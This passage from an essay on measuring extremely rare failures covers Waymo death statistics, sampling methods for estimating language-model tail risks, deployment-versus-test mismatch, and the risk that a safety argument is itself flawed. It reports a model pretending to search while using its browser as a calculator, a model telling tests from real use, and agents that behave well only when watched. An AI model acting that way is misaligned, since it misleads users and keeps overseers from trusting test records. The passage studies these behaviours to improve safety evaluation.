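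The record is much less informative about deaths. The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Counting this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Excluding it because the Waymo was not at fault would be reasonable only if the figure for human drivers also excluded those who were not at fault.

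Being safer than people is also a much lower standard than effective perfection. A fleet with the human death rate would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, on average. A good record is evidence only about the conditions in which the cars drove. *Fortune* also reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure.

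### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Measuring a rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million samples. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer samples, and have recently tried them on language models.

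#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers use an altered version of the agent that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. They give each failure a weight:

weight = chance of this output from the original / chance of this output from the altered version

The average weight, counting each success as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version will be harmful, so the average weight is about 1 in 10,000, the original model's true rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

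Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made unsafe versions of five small open models by adjusting their internal activity. Their risk estimates for 313 harmful requests generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth as many samples. They also found that a single attempt can be misleading, since Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

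Small changes in the wording of a request greatly changed the estimated rate of harmful responses. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully about 5 times in a trillion to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 times in 1,000 to a version that asked about ways to "belittle someone". They confirmed that rewordings with high estimates did produce harmful answers, but they could not check the lowest estimates this way because their direct comparison used only 10,000 samples per request.

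The altered version must fail in all the ways the original does. If the original has two equally common ways to fail and the altered version almost never shows one of them, most estimates will be about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. Occasionally that failure will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

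Kim, Gu and colleagues altered the questions instead of the model, generating about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. They then learned to sample the versions that caused failures. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Concentrating on such cases reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. Taking a majority vote among several answers made the failures more concentrated, because it removed the occasional slips and left the mistakes that the model kept repeating.

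The error rates measured in the paper were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well above the one in 100,000 implied by the "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) in its title. The paper left out combinations of models and problems with too few failures to measure, which are the ones closest to effective perfection.

#### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another method treats a rare failure as the last of several more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on through six steps, the longest answers have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. At each step, the tester keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers and searches for similar ones, so no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

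Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate, with as few as 200 evaluations, how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. However, they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

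*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the output, so its estimate is zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead divide the writing of a single answer into stages. They periodically move their samples towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, so they don't have to train a second model.

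These methods need a measure of how close the agent has come to failing. When the failure is an overlong answer, length can be that measure. But a payments program may copy an account number wrongly without any earlier sign of error, and then there are no intermediate steps to sample.

#### Extrapolating from the extremes

Engineers who design flood defences use the highest floods on record to estimate how high a rarer one would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do something similar with prompts. They first estimate the chance, h, that each test prompt produces a certain harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

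score = −ln(−ln(h))

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest score to expect in a much larger set.

In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 34% of the forecasts were too low. An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable if the forecast is a thousand times below the limit, but not if it is only just below. The method also assumes that the line continues beyond the test. A rare kind of prompt that works in a completely different way, and is missing from the first 900, would not affect the line.

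### When use differs from the test

These estimates apply only to the mix of situations the testers sampled. If an agent always fails in one situation, and that situation is 10,000 times more common in use than in the test, more testing on the same mix won't reveal the true error rate.

Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the mix of inputs in use must be identical to the mix in the test. One of their examples is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a special combination of inputs. The supplier's records contain no failures from this mode, because nobody considers it normal use. But if the customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will stop doing its job. In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working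 properly.

An error rate predicted before release can be much lower than the actual rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI data to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer with one from the new model. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

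This 21-fold error arose mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional type of test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. In 62% to 76% of cases in traditional alignment tests, the model reasoned about how people were overseeing it, compared with 0.12% in real use. The simulated conversations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures.

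An agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it will produce the same clean test record as a reliable agent. Since the record is equally likely from either agent, by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the odds of which one the owner has. To tell the two apart, the owner would need tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, records of its real use, or evidence about how it works.

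### Doubt about the argument

Where testing can't settle the matter, people have to rely on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

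Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million million, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total is:

10^-12 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The risk is therefore about one in a million, a million times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A smaller calculated figure would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even with a figure that small, the same doubts about the argument would leave the total at about one in a million.

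#### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out even if the theory is right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the calculation may be wrong, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The chance that an argument is sound is therefore:

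P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

One safety argument for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York State, had about 30 steps and put the risk of turning the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

The argument that the collider was safe treated the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody on a destroyed planet would be alive to consider the question. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this gap five years after the collider started running. They corrected the argument and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

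#### Independent arguments and objections

A second argument can reduce the risk in the same way as a second check. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both are flawed is one in 1,000, the total risk is about one in a billion, compared with one in a million for a single argument. The physicists who assessed the black-hole risk used three arguments in sequence, each intended to hold if the previous ones failed. Like checks, arguments can fail together if they share a mistaken assumption.

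One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is right for ordinary probabilities, but when the calculated risk is one in a million million, almost any other figure would be higher. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

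They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a calculated risk of one in a billion at face value. If their method would raise that risk to one in a million, the weighted average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

As with a proof, doubt about the argument adds to the chance of error only once, however many acts the agent performs. If the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, a calculated 1% chance of error over the whole run rises to at most 1.1%, but a claimed chance of one in a trillion would not be credible. This doubt limits how small an error budget anyone can credibly claim, but it doesn't by itself limit the horizon.

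### Hume's regress

Any judgement of the chance that an argument is flawed could itself be wrong. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that this kind of doubt has no end. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people sometimes misapply them, so a merchant's sum is only probably correct. To know how probable, the merchant has to judge how reliable their arithmetic is. But that judgement is fallible too, and so is any judgement of its reliability.

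Hume thought that every new doubt must weaken the original belief. If each review leaves 99% of the merchant's confidence, half of it is gone after 69 reviews and 99% of it after about 460. He wrote that "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*", and concluded that reasoning, left to itself, would destroy all belief. He didn't expect this to happen to anyone, because he thought nature makes people form judgements just as it makes them breathe. He inferred that belief must depend more on feeling than on reason.

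One reply to Hume is that confidence can keep decreasing forever without approaching zero. If the first review leaves 90% of the confidence, the second 99%, the third 99.9% and so on, about 89% remains after infinitely many reviews. The same arithmetic gives an agent with falling error rates a chance of never erring. Hume would need to explain why the doubts don't shrink quickly enough.

Another reply is that reviewing a judgement need not weaken it. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that a second look can confirm the first. Someone who is unsure how reliable they are may be either more or less reliable than they think. A merchant who believes their sums are right 90% of the time, but thinks the true figure could equally be 85% or 95%, should still be 90% confident in their next sum.

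David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg give a mathematical reply in *Fading Foundations* (2017). Multiplying the probabilities together, as in the merchant's case, leaves out the chance that a belief is true even though the judgement supporting it is mistaken. This is the second term in the formula used by Ord and colleagues. Suppose each judgement has a 99% chance of being right if the next one in the chain is right, and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Over an endless chain, the probability x that a judgement is right must satisfy:

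x = 0.99x + 0.5(1 − x)

The solution is about 98%. Each further level has about half the influence of the one before, so doubts at distant levels have little effect. Confidence disappears only if a mistaken judgement at one level guarantees a mistake at the level below.

Hume's reviews also differ from the checks that make errors rarer. In Hume's reviews, the merchant only considers how far to trust the sum and doesn't change it. In a useful check, the merchant examines the sum itself, for example by adding the figures in a different order, and can then correct it. Say the sum has a 99% chance of being right. If it passes a check that catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct sum, that chance rises to 99.9%.

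The check may itself be faulty, but this doesn't restart the decline in confidence. Passing a fallible check still raises confidence, as long as the check is more likely to accept a right act than a wrong one. If there is a 1% chance that the check accepts everything, a sum that passes still has about a 99.89% chance of being right. Von Neumann's restoring stages similarly remove more errors than their own faulty parts add.
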